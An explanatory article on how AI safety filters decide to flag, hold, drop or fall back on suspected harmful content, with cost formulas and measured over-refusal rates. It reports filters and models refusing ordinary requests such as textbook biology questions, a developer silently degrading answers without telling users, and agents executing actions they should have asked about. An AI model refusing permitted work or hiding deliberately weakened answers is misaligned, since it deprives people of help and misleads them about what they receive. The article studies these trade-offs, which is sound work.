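# When AI safety filters are wrong: dropping, holding or flagging suspected harmful content

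## What can a safety filter do when it suspects harm, and which mistakes can be undone?

An AI safety filter is software around a language model that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Developers add one because training a model to decline dangerous requests works only some of the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that 86% of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden answers) succeeded against a model without filters, and 4.4% succeeded with Anthropic's first generation of filters.

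*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of safety filters, lists several components a filter can have: banned phrases, a second language model that judges the first one's answers, monitors that can halt a model while it runs code, and classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that score a request or an answer for suspected harm. The paper proves that no filter can perfectly enforce a rule about what a text means or causes. The proof doesn't set a minimum average error, so a filter can still be accurate enough to be useful. But filters in real use will stop some legitimate content and let some harmful content through. Depending on what happens to the content a filter marks, a person may recover from a mistake within seconds or not at all.

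### Where a filter looks

Microsoft lists four places where customers of its Foundry platform can apply filters: the user's input, the instruction an agent sends to a tool, the material the tool returns, and the final output. The middle two apply only to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software. Anthropic's classifiers also cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that text the user never typed can therefore set the filter off.

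Checks on the output run while the model is still writing. Anthropic's newer classifier, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens (word fragments), each together with the conversation before it. It can therefore block an answer after the user has already read the first half. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's service instead buffers each chunk of the answer by default and scans it before release, which adds some delay.

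### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A classifier gives content a score, and the filter acts when that score is above a threshold. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1 in every harm category, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. The probability can be low even when the severity is high, as with a question about a deadly poison that is almost certainly innocent but would be very serious if it weren't. Customers choose the level at which the filter blocks, and under the standard method either score can trigger a block.

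At any threshold, the filter will treat some legitimate content as harmful (false positives) and let some harmful content through (leakage). Lowering the threshold reduces leakage but adds false positives. One way to choose a threshold is to decide what share of ordinary conversations the filter may interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

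The chance that a flagged request is really harmful depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. (Anthropic reports the 0.05% figure for its newer system; the other numbers are invented.) The filter then flags 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, defines precision as the share of flagged content that is truly unsafe, which here is 16%. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 95%. So when harm is rare enough, a filter that rarely flags harmless requests can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

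### A filter's block and a model's refusal

Users often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. When a model declines because its developer trained it to, the refusal is ordinary text, and the user can reply with an explanation. A filter's block comes from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block in the interface that programmers use to reach Claude is a stop signal with a category such as "cyber". Replying with an explanation doesn't help, because the refusals continue until someone removes or rewrites the message that triggered the block. Google's filter clears the blocked answer and gives the model no feedback about it. Over-refusal means declining legitimate requests, whether the model or a separate filter does so.

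The two also differ in how well an outsider can check them. *Aletheia* (2026) presents a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, in which a screening program examines the clinician's text before the model receives it and turns away questions about drug doses. Its developers put that rule in code because code gives the same result every time and a regulator can test it. A model that follows a written instruction offers neither. Their program looks for two signs at once, a request and a hazard. A hazard word alone would also have rejected a plain note that a patient had already received an antibiotic. (Most classifiers are less transparent than a rule of this kind, though they too work outside the model.)

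### Four tests, and a question at 2 a.m.

An intervention is recoverable if its victim can learn of it, contest it, and get back what she lost in time for it to matter. That gives four tests:

- Notice: the person knows that the filter acted.
- Survival: the content, or the work around it, still exists.
- Reversal: someone has the power to change the decision.
- Timing: the change comes while it is still of use.

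In an invented case, it is 2 a.m. and a nurse in a small hospital is looking after a patient who may have eaten oleander, a poisonous garden shrub. She pastes her notes into an AI model and asks how the toxin affects the heart and how many hours the danger lasts. She needs the answer within about ten minutes. A poisoner might ask much the same thing, and a classifier has little besides the text to tell the nurse from the poisoner.

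Filters do catch questions close to hers. Anthropic lists toxicology among the areas where the classifiers on its Opus 5.5 model step in, although everyday health questions should pass. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) records refusals by Fable 5, another Anthropic model, on five of eight medical benchmarks. On two of these, the refusals clustered in basic science, including how drugs act on receptors, a topic close to how a toxin acts on the heart. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

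### From a flag to a ban

The mildest response is allow-and-flag, in which the filter delivers the content, records the suspicion, and leaves any action for later. Microsoft offers this as "annotate mode", which reports that a classifier flagged something but filters nothing. The nurse gets her full answer at once. She may never hear of the flag, so this response fails the notice test, but she hasn't yet lost anything that would need to be restored. If somebody later acts on the record, the tests apply to that action.

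Because a mistaken flag does little harm, the threshold for flagging can be lower. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) applies this reasoning to a clinical AI system, using a model that predicts which queries are likely to end in rejection. The study uses a strict setting for withholding answers, with a precision of 0.88 and three false positives in the test set. Its looser setting for flags catches nearly all the problem queries but produces many more false alarms.

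A hold keeps the flagged content back until a further check releases or rejects it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check, after which the answer either continues or may not appear. The nurse sees a notice, her question is kept, and the second check can reverse the first verdict without her doing anything. The weak point is timing, because OpenAI tells users only that a response can take longer than usual. A fifteen-second delay would hardly affect her, but a hold that lasts until a specialist arrives at nine is as bad for her patient as a flat refusal. In June 2026 OpenAI also offered people who were waiting a retry with a faster, less capable model, which at least let them choose whether to keep waiting. Other holds are too brief for anyone to notice. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, a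 classifier that needs little compute passes about a tenth of all traffic to a more accurate one, and only the second can refuse.

In a fallback, a less capable model answers the flagged request. When Claude falls back, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The nurse gets an answer immediately and can continue her conversation. She can only partly reverse the fallback. She can switch back to the stronger model, but the same message may trigger the filter again unless she edits it. She also can't tell what the weaker model's answer left out. That is probably not much for a poison as well documented as oleander, but for a rare poison it could be the information she needed.

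A drop refuses or discards the flagged content at once, with no further check. The nurse will usually see a message, but an app can accidentally fail to show one. Anthropic's interface returns a block as a successful response, not as an error, so a hospital app whose programmers watched only for errors might show her an empty or broken-off answer. She still has her notes if she kept a copy. She can press a feedback button or write to the company's support staff, which may improve the filter for later users, but nobody will read her question at 2 a.m. and release the answer. She can reword the question and try again, though OpenAI warns that this may not work.

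Suspension removes the user's access to the account as well as the answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists increasingly severe measures against suspected violators, from a warning through slower or limited access to suspension and termination, and states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The company may also temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules, according to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*.

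A nurse whose account was suspended would know what had happened. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and to export their data, with restrictions in some cases, so she would keep much of her work. Staff can also reverse the suspension. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. But the company warns that replies are slower than normal, and an appeal would not be decided by ten past two.

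A suspension can affect people who had no part in what triggered it. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which govern access to certain models for programmers, a whole organisation can lose access after suspicious activity if it has not given each user a separate identifier. The limit lasts seven days unless support staff lift it sooner. If a similar rule covered toxicology, one nurse's question could cut off her entire hospital's access to the tool.

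### Altering the answer in secret

Silent alteration gives the user a deliberately worse answer that looks like a normal one. It does not fit on this scale, because the filter neither withholds the answer nor hands the request to another model under a visible label. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard of this type for requests about building frontier language models. According to the company's description, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), the methods included changes to the prompt and to the model's internal workings, and the company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised a day after the release and said it would make the safeguard visible.

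Anthropic never applied this to medicine, but if someone did, the nurse would receive a fluent answer in which the hours of danger were vague or missing. A filter that fails the test of notice also fails the other three, because she cannot contest a decision she doesn't know about. A refusal would have given her a reason to ring a poison centre, and this answer would not, so in that respect she is worse off than after a drop. The developer loses out too, because users cannot report false positives they cannot see, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out. Anthropic gave its reason for secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. It argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

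### Harm that nobody can call back

Leakage can be as final as a wrongful block. A social network can take down a harmful post an hour after letting it through. Some people will have read it and a few may have copied it, but removal still protects everyone who hasn't seen it. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so removal is too late once that person has read it. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that some of these users received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts, which can prevent further questions from those accounts, but the users have already read the guides.

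If a poisoner had asked the question about oleander, allow-and-flag would have done little more than notify the developer. A drop would have kept the answer from the poisoner, but the nurse would have lost ten minutes that no appeal could return. A quick and accurate hold could serve both cases, but only if the further check found something in the conversation that the first one missed.

Some harmful content that gets past a filter does no damage until a further step is taken, so a later check can still help. If an agent drafts a fraudulent email, for example, a filter on the tool call can stop the agent from sending it. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to review each proposed action before it runs, and to pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them.

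## How do you work out which response costs least?

The best response to a suspicious request depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad each possible mistake would be. People tend to overestimate the likelihood because they forget how rare harmful requests are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 daily requests are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless requests instead of 0.05%, it would raise 9,999 false alarms a day, and the share of its flags that are right would fall from 16% to under 1%. Some real filters wrongly flag an even larger share of harmless requests.

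The base-rate fallacy is the failure to allow for a low base rate. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the idea to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only two thirds of the alarms would be real even if the software detected every break-in. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share from two thirds to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of the alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still be paying attention to them.

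Test results can hide the problem when half of the test items are harmful, because 99% of the flags from the filter above would then be right. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also estimates precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the items are harmful.

A flagged request is still about 94 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. Whether its 0.94% chance of being harmful justifies dropping it depends on how bad it is to drop a harmless request compared with letting a harmful one through.

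### Allow or drop

Let p be the chance that an item is harmful, B the cost of wrongly dropping a legitimate item, and L the cost of letting a harmful one pass. Letting the item through costs p × L on average, because it does harm only with probability p. Dropping it costs (1 − p) × B. The filter should therefore drop the item when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

p > B / (B + L)

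The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrongful block (B) costs 10 and a leak (L) costs 1,000, one leak is as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, and the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. These numbers are invented, as are the other costs below. With them, the filter should drop a request that is 99% likely to be harmless, because a 1% chance of harm is just above the threshold.

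The average flagged request in the example falls just below that threshold. With no filter, the 100 harmful requests cost 100,000 a day. If the filter drops everything it flags, the 9,999 wrongful blocks cost 99,990 and the five missed requests cost 5,000, for a total of 104,990. Dropping every flagged request therefore costs slightly more than having no filter, even though it stops 95% of the harmful requests.

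Orfila, Carbo and Ribagorda (2004), in *Decision Model Analysis for Spam*, found the same effect in email. They took a filter that caught 99.5% of spam and wrongly caught 3% of legitimate mail, and assumed that losing a real message was at least as bad as receiving a spam one. The filter was worthless when less than 1% of the mail was spam. If losing a real message was five times as bad, the filter was worthless when less than 10% was spam. A filter with graded scores can still be useful at such low rates if it drops only the items that score highest.

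### Adding a hold

Let h be the cost of a hold, which includes both the user's delay and the work of the further check. Assume for now that the reviewer, whether a person or a program, never errs. A hold then costs h whatever the item turns out to be. It is cheaper than letting the item through when h is less than p × L, and cheaper than dropping it when h is less than (1 − p) × B. That gives three ranges:

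- Allow when p is below h/L.
- Hold when p is between h/L and 1 − h/B.
- Drop when p is above 1 − h/B.

If h is 1, the filter should hold everything with a chance of harm between 0.001 and 0.9. The average flag has a 0.0094 chance of harm, well inside that range. Holding all 10,094 flags costs 10,094 a day, and the five misses bring the total to 15,094, compared with roughly 100,000 for either of the other policies.

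The band exists only if h is below BL/(B + L), which is 9.9 here. At the two-way threshold, allowing and dropping both do that much harm on average, and at any other probability one of them does less. For the nurse's oleander question, a hold until morning is as bad as a drop, so h is 10 and there is no band.

Engineers call this third choice the reject option, where "reject" means declining to decide, not blocking content. Chow (1970) described the best rule for using it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, with a cost of 1 for each mistake and c for each abstention. The system abstains whenever the probability lies between c and 1 − c, so if c is 0.2, it decides only when it is more than 80% sure. Setting B and L to 1 and h to c in the formulas above gives the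 same limits. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) similarly derives one probability below which a doctor should withhold treatment and another above which she should treat without further tests.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same difficulty as Axelsson. Where hackers are rare, responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the system pointless. The paper proposes policies of waiting before responding.

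A low probability of harm is not always a good reason to let an item through. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous items, where the two classes overlap, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. Novel items include inputs designed to mislead the classifier. A new type of jailbreak might score close to zero and pass under the three-way rule, so a developer who wants to hold it needs a separate check for unfamiliar items.

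The arithmetic is easy, but many models are bad at recognising when they should ask the user. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard to decide whether an AI agent should execute an action, ask the user, or refuse, and compared it with general-purpose models on 1,436 recorded steps. The small open models executed more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the safe actions, but it also executed more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about. The best of the large models, since superseded, chose correctly about 70 to 73% of the time.

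The same method works for any other response. You estimate each response's cost if the item is harmless and its cost if the item is harmful, weight the two by their probabilities, and pick the response with the lowest total. Suppose a fallback to a weaker model has a cost of 2 for a legitimate user, because the answer is poorer, and a cost of 200 for a harmful user, because of the damage the answer does. If no hold is available, the fallback has the lowest total when p is between about 0.0025 and 0.038, allowing does below that range, and dropping does above it.

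### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers release some harmful items and reject some legitimate ones. Let s be the share of harmful items that the reviewer catches, and f the share of legitimate items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. A hold now costs h + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB, where the second term is the harm the reviewer misses and the third is the cost of the wrongful rejections. Comparing this with the other two responses moves the limits of the hold band:

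- Lower limit: (h + fB) / (sL + fB)
- Upper limit: ((1 − f)B − h) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − s)L)

If the reviewer misjudges 10% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the lower limit rises from 0.001 to 0.0022. The upper limit falls from 0.9 to 0.073, because the reviewer now releases one harmful request in ten, at a cost of 1,000 each. A request with a 30% chance of harm, which was worth holding under a perfect reviewer, should now be dropped without review. The average flag in the example is still inside the band, but holding all the flags now costs about 34,600 a day instead of 15,094.

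The error rates may also get worse with use. A reviewer would see one harmful request in every 106 of those flags, and reviewers who almost never find anything stop looking carefully. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations and mills stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Chen and colleagues warn that routine confirmation requests train users to approve the most serious ones without checking. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* states that a token human approval step is not responsible oversight. In the formula, such a step is a hold with s close to zero.

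In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used 970 prompts to test Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, as a safety filter for a small language model. One design blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. The other passed prompts below 0.3, blocked those at 0.9 or above, and had Jev check the language model's answers to the rest.

The second design cut refusals of harmless prompts from 27 to 10 out of 250, but it also answered 40 of 720 harmful prompts, up from 17. The check let through an answer to "What is suicide?", which the single threshold had blocked. But 6 of the 13 answers it stopped were safe, including one about choking an opponent in judo. After the researchers tuned both designs' thresholds, the design with the check did modestly better on the tuning data, but not consistently better on prompts they had set aside.

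The better design depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, as well as on the weight given to each kind of error. Three quarters of the test set was harmful, and if one leak counts as much as 100 wrongful blocks, the single threshold does much better on it. In traffic where only 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, wrongful refusals would make up most of the weighted total.

### How recoverability changes the threshold

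Appeals lower B, and later enforcement lowers L. If appeals restore 80% of what a wrongly blocked user loses, B falls from 10 to 2 and the two-way threshold falls to about 0.002. Good appeals therefore justify a stricter filter, which blocks more legitimate requests but does less harm each time. If later action can undo 90% of the harm from a leak, L falls to 100 and the threshold rises to about 0.09, which justifies a looser filter.

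| What people can undo | B | L | Drop above (no hold available) | Hold between (h = 1, perfect reviewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mistake | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.001 and 0.9 |
| 80% of a wrongful block | 2 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.001 and 0.5 |
| 90% of a leak | 10 | 100 | 0.091 | 0.01 and 0.9 |
| Both of these | 2 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.01 and 0.5 |

Appeals also narrow the hold band, since a drop that somebody quickly reverses is not very different from a hold.

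The 80% has to be an average over everyone the filter wrongly blocks, including those who never appeal. If an appeal restores everything but only one in ten of these people appeals, B falls only to 9 and the threshold hardly changes. The average also hides the people appeals cannot help. The nurse needs her answer within ten minutes, so her own B is still 10. If the filter is made stricter because other people's appeals succeed, it is more likely to block her.

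Spam researchers worked out the link between recovery and thresholds in 2000. In email a wrongful block is usually the worse mistake, so their thresholds are high. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, considered three ways of treating suspected spam:

- If the filter deletes the message, losing a real one is as bad as letting 999 spam messages through, and the threshold is 0.999.
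- If the filter returns it with a request to resend to a private address, the ratio is 9 and the threshold 0.9.
- If the filter only marks it, the ratio is 1 and the threshold 0.5.

In a companion paper, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing four versions of a spam filter with no filter. When the filter deleted suspected spam, two versions did worse than no filter, and the other two did better only at one exact setting and with all of the training data. When it returned those messages to the sender, every version cut the total cost to less than a third of what it was without a filter.

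However, Orfila and colleagues point out that a false positive can still do great damage if the user never opens the folder where the filter puts suspected spam.

### When both mistakes are irreversible

Economists have studied the more general question of whether to wait before doing something irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently showed that uncertainty can be a reason to wait. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

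Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a tract of land that a planner can develop this year, next year or never. Suppose the planner will learn by next year whether development is worth 6 more than preservation or 4 less, and the two outcomes are equally likely. On average, development is worth 1 more than preservation. A planner who waits can develop in the good case and preserve in the bad one, for an average gain of 3. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 2, and developing now makes sense only if it brings in more than 2 this year. Analysts who use only the average will develop too readily, and Fisher says he has made this mistake himself.

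This tendency to wait is called the irreversibility effect. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. A hold can meet the third condition because it allows time to learn more before the filter delivers or discards the content, but the delay helps only if a check can turn up new information.

Irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether a filter should deliver or drop suspected harmful content, because both can do harm that can't be undone. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same problem in environmental economics. Pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting sooner, but money sunk into preventing it can't be recovered, which favours acting later. In the oleander question, nobody can take back an answer delivered to the poisoner or return the ten minutes the nurse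 loses to a drop. Irreversibility favours holding over either delivering or dropping, but only where the wait itself does little harm. When a patient is deteriorating, h approaches B, the hold band closes, and the decision again depends on the sizes of B and L.

### What the formulas leave out

When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the threshold depends almost entirely on a guess at L. With B at 10, raising L from one billion to ten billion lowers the threshold from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, and no classifier can distinguish between probabilities like these.

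One alternative is to limit how often harm happens instead of putting a number on how bad it is. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) caps the share of attacks that the filter misses, then allows as much legitimate use as possible within that cap. Its guarantee depends on a sample of data that new types of attack may not resemble, and somebody still has to choose the cap. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a stricter "pessimistic" threshold, equal to the lowest score of any known harmful item. This catches every known harmful item, but a single item with an unusually low score can make the filter block many more harmless requests.

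Blocking can also cause extreme harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that even a filter that stopped every unsafe output could create risk through what it excludes. For example, a filter could delay work on a vaccine. B may therefore need the same worst-case treatment as L.

The formulas also need p to be a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A score is calibrated if, among items that score 0.3, about 30% are harmful. Suppose a developer trains and calibrates a classifier on data that is half harmful, then uses it on traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. A score of 0.9 now corresponds to a real probability of about 0.0009, which is too low even for a hold in the first example. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a threshold based on costs alone is safe only when the model is calibrated and the data are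 representative and plentiful. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities Chow's rule requires are impossible to obtain in practice. It describes methods that instead choose the two limits from measured error rates. One of these methods caps the share of items the system may set aside, which would suit a service with few reviewers.

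The threshold also depends on whose costs count. B falls on the blocked user, L mostly on strangers, and h on the user and the reviewer together. Androutsopoulos and colleagues allow that the ratio for returned mail could drop from 9 to 1 if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work. That lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the sender has just as much work to do. An AI developer who feels only a tenth of what a wrongful block costs the user would set B at 1 and drop requests at a probability of about 0.001, a tenth of the threshold that the original costs give. Adding up the costs also hides how they are distributed, because a hundred blocks have the same total cost in the formula whether they affect a hundred people once each or one toxicologist a hundred times.

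Some people object to putting numbers on these harms. They think no number of convenient answers can offset the wrong of helping someone commit murder, so a filter should treat it as forbidden. Chen and colleagues build a version of this rule into their guard. The customer can adjust how often it asks the user, but no setting overrides a refusal. But somebody must still decide how suspicious a request has to look before the prohibition applies. A developer who drops requests once the probability of harm reaches 0.001 accepts up to 999 wrongful blocks to prevent one leak, even if nobody ever assigned numbers to those harms. A defender of the prohibition can accept that arithmetic and still deny that it is the reason for the rule. They may also have to admit that turning away an innocent person as a suspect is a wrong that B omits, since B measures only lost time and work.

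## How often do AI filters stop legitimate requests?

Any estimate of a filter's drawbacks needs its false positive rate. For Claude Fable 5, published figures that could be read as that rate range from 0.01% to 100%. Most of these figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of prompts, some were measured with the model's filters switched off, and some count whole sessions while others count single questions.

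### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by collecting harmless prompts that sound dangerous and counting how many a model declines. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), an early test set, contains 250 of them. One type plays on words with two meanings, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). The set also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, running with the instructions Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%.

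Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger set, *OR-Bench*, by having language models rewrite toxic requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming. It has 80,000 of these prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 toxic prompts. Among a few dozen models, those that refused a larger share of the toxic prompts usually refused a larger share of the harmless ones too. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

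Recent models decline very few prompts like these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, gives results for prompts on sensitive subjects that a model should answer, and for harmful prompts in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model first on its own and then on claude.ai, its consumer app, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) adds safety rules.

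| Model | Harmless prompts declined, bare | Harmless prompts declined, claude.ai | Harmful prompts assisted, bare | Harmful prompts assisted, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Within each model, reducing harmful assistance still means declining more harmless prompts. The system prompt cuts Fable 5.1's harmful assistance by more than 90%, but the model then declines about one harmless prompt in 300. The trade-off is much weaker between models. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gives less harmful assistance than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and also declines fewer harmless prompts. The pattern in *OR-Bench* therefore seems to reflect how developers were training models at the time more than any fixed limit.

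Both error rates also depend on what the graders count as harmful. Most of the gap between the bare Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful prompts comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders flagged many answers like this for their practical detail, even when the model discouraged drug use. A drugs charity might well consider some of those answers legitimate, and by that standard a model that refused to give them would be over-refusing.

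Anthropic ran all of these tests without the classifiers it uses in production. The 0.01% for Fable 5 is therefore the rate at which the model declines requests on its own, and users never use the model without those classifiers.

Tests of separate filters tend to give higher rates. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 (2024), a classifier that other developers can download, reports a false positive rate of 4% on Meta's own English test set. The single-threshold filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested refused 11% of harmless prompts. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because the tests use borderline prompts, while most people ask chatbots for everyday help, such as with an email.

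### Rates in live traffic

A developer can find out roughly how often a filter blocks legitimate requests by running it on real traffic. If the filter looks for something rare, nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the share it blocks is a fair estimate of the false positive rate.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's first generation of filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. An early version withstood attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The improved version raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in their sample, and used 23.7% more computing power for each answer. The later system reduced both false positives and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues reported that it refused 0.05% of live traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing power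 of a simpler design, in which one large classifier reads every exchange in full.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its safeguards step in during under 5% of sessions on average, citing early data in which more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Although 5% is a hundred times the earlier figure of 0.05%, the two figures differ in three ways.

A session can contain many requests, and one fallback is enough to count the whole session. The filters were also much broader than Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers, which blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry and many about cybersecurity. Anthropic chose this breadth to release the model sooner. The 5% also counts every fallback, including those that stopped somebody dangerous. It is therefore an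 upper limit on the share of all sessions that the filter wrongly interrupted, but a biologist can't use it to estimate how many of her own sessions will be interrupted.

### What outside testers recorded

Companies that benchmark models ran into the filters within days, and how often the filters triggered depended on the questions asked. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. It recorded fallbacks on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, a set of realistic office and professional tasks.

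*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from other testers. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On Agents' Last Exam, which uses long tasks with checkable outcomes, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

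Vals AI also published two sets of scores, one that let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 could add points only on questions that Fable 5 had refused, so the filters must have stopped at least 37% of that set.

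Testers could also miss the fallbacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had been testing.

### The 120 exam questions

The 100% comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test that a little-known author put online in June 2026. The test used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Three subjects were unrelated to weapons, and three were ordinary coursework in or near biology and chemistry. The last two were virology and computer security, where the filter would be expected to react. A script put each question to Fable 5 in a fresh session of Claude Code, asked for only the letter of the answer, and logged whether it received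 an answer or an error. It then did the same with Opus 4.8.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

In total, 43 of 120 requests were blocked, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered everything, so the script and the wording of the questions can't explain the blocks. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, which is textbook chemistry. Nothing in these questions would help anybody build a weapon, and since they come from a public exam set with known answers, it's hard to argue that any of the 43 blocks was right.

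The test is limited because the author used one version of one program at one point in time, and warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. The filter's brief reaction to "What is protein?" may be an example. The test also used only 15 questions per subject, and these were the first 15 in a file, not a random sample. Even if they had been random, 15 blocks out of 15 in high-school biology would be compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and 0 out of 45 in the three unrelated subjects with a rate of up to about 8%.

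The finding that the filter blocks school biology more often than virology is tentative, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the filter treated the two subjects identically. The broader gap between the life sciences and everything else is far too large to attribute to chance. It also agrees with Anthropic's later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which states that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

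The overall 36% means very little because it depends on the mix of subjects. It would have been 0% with only the three unrelated subjects and 71% with only the three coursework subjects. The 0% for computer security also needs careful interpretation, because Vals AI found nearly 100% in the same field. The filter probably reacts to requests to do something, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but not to exam questions about concepts.

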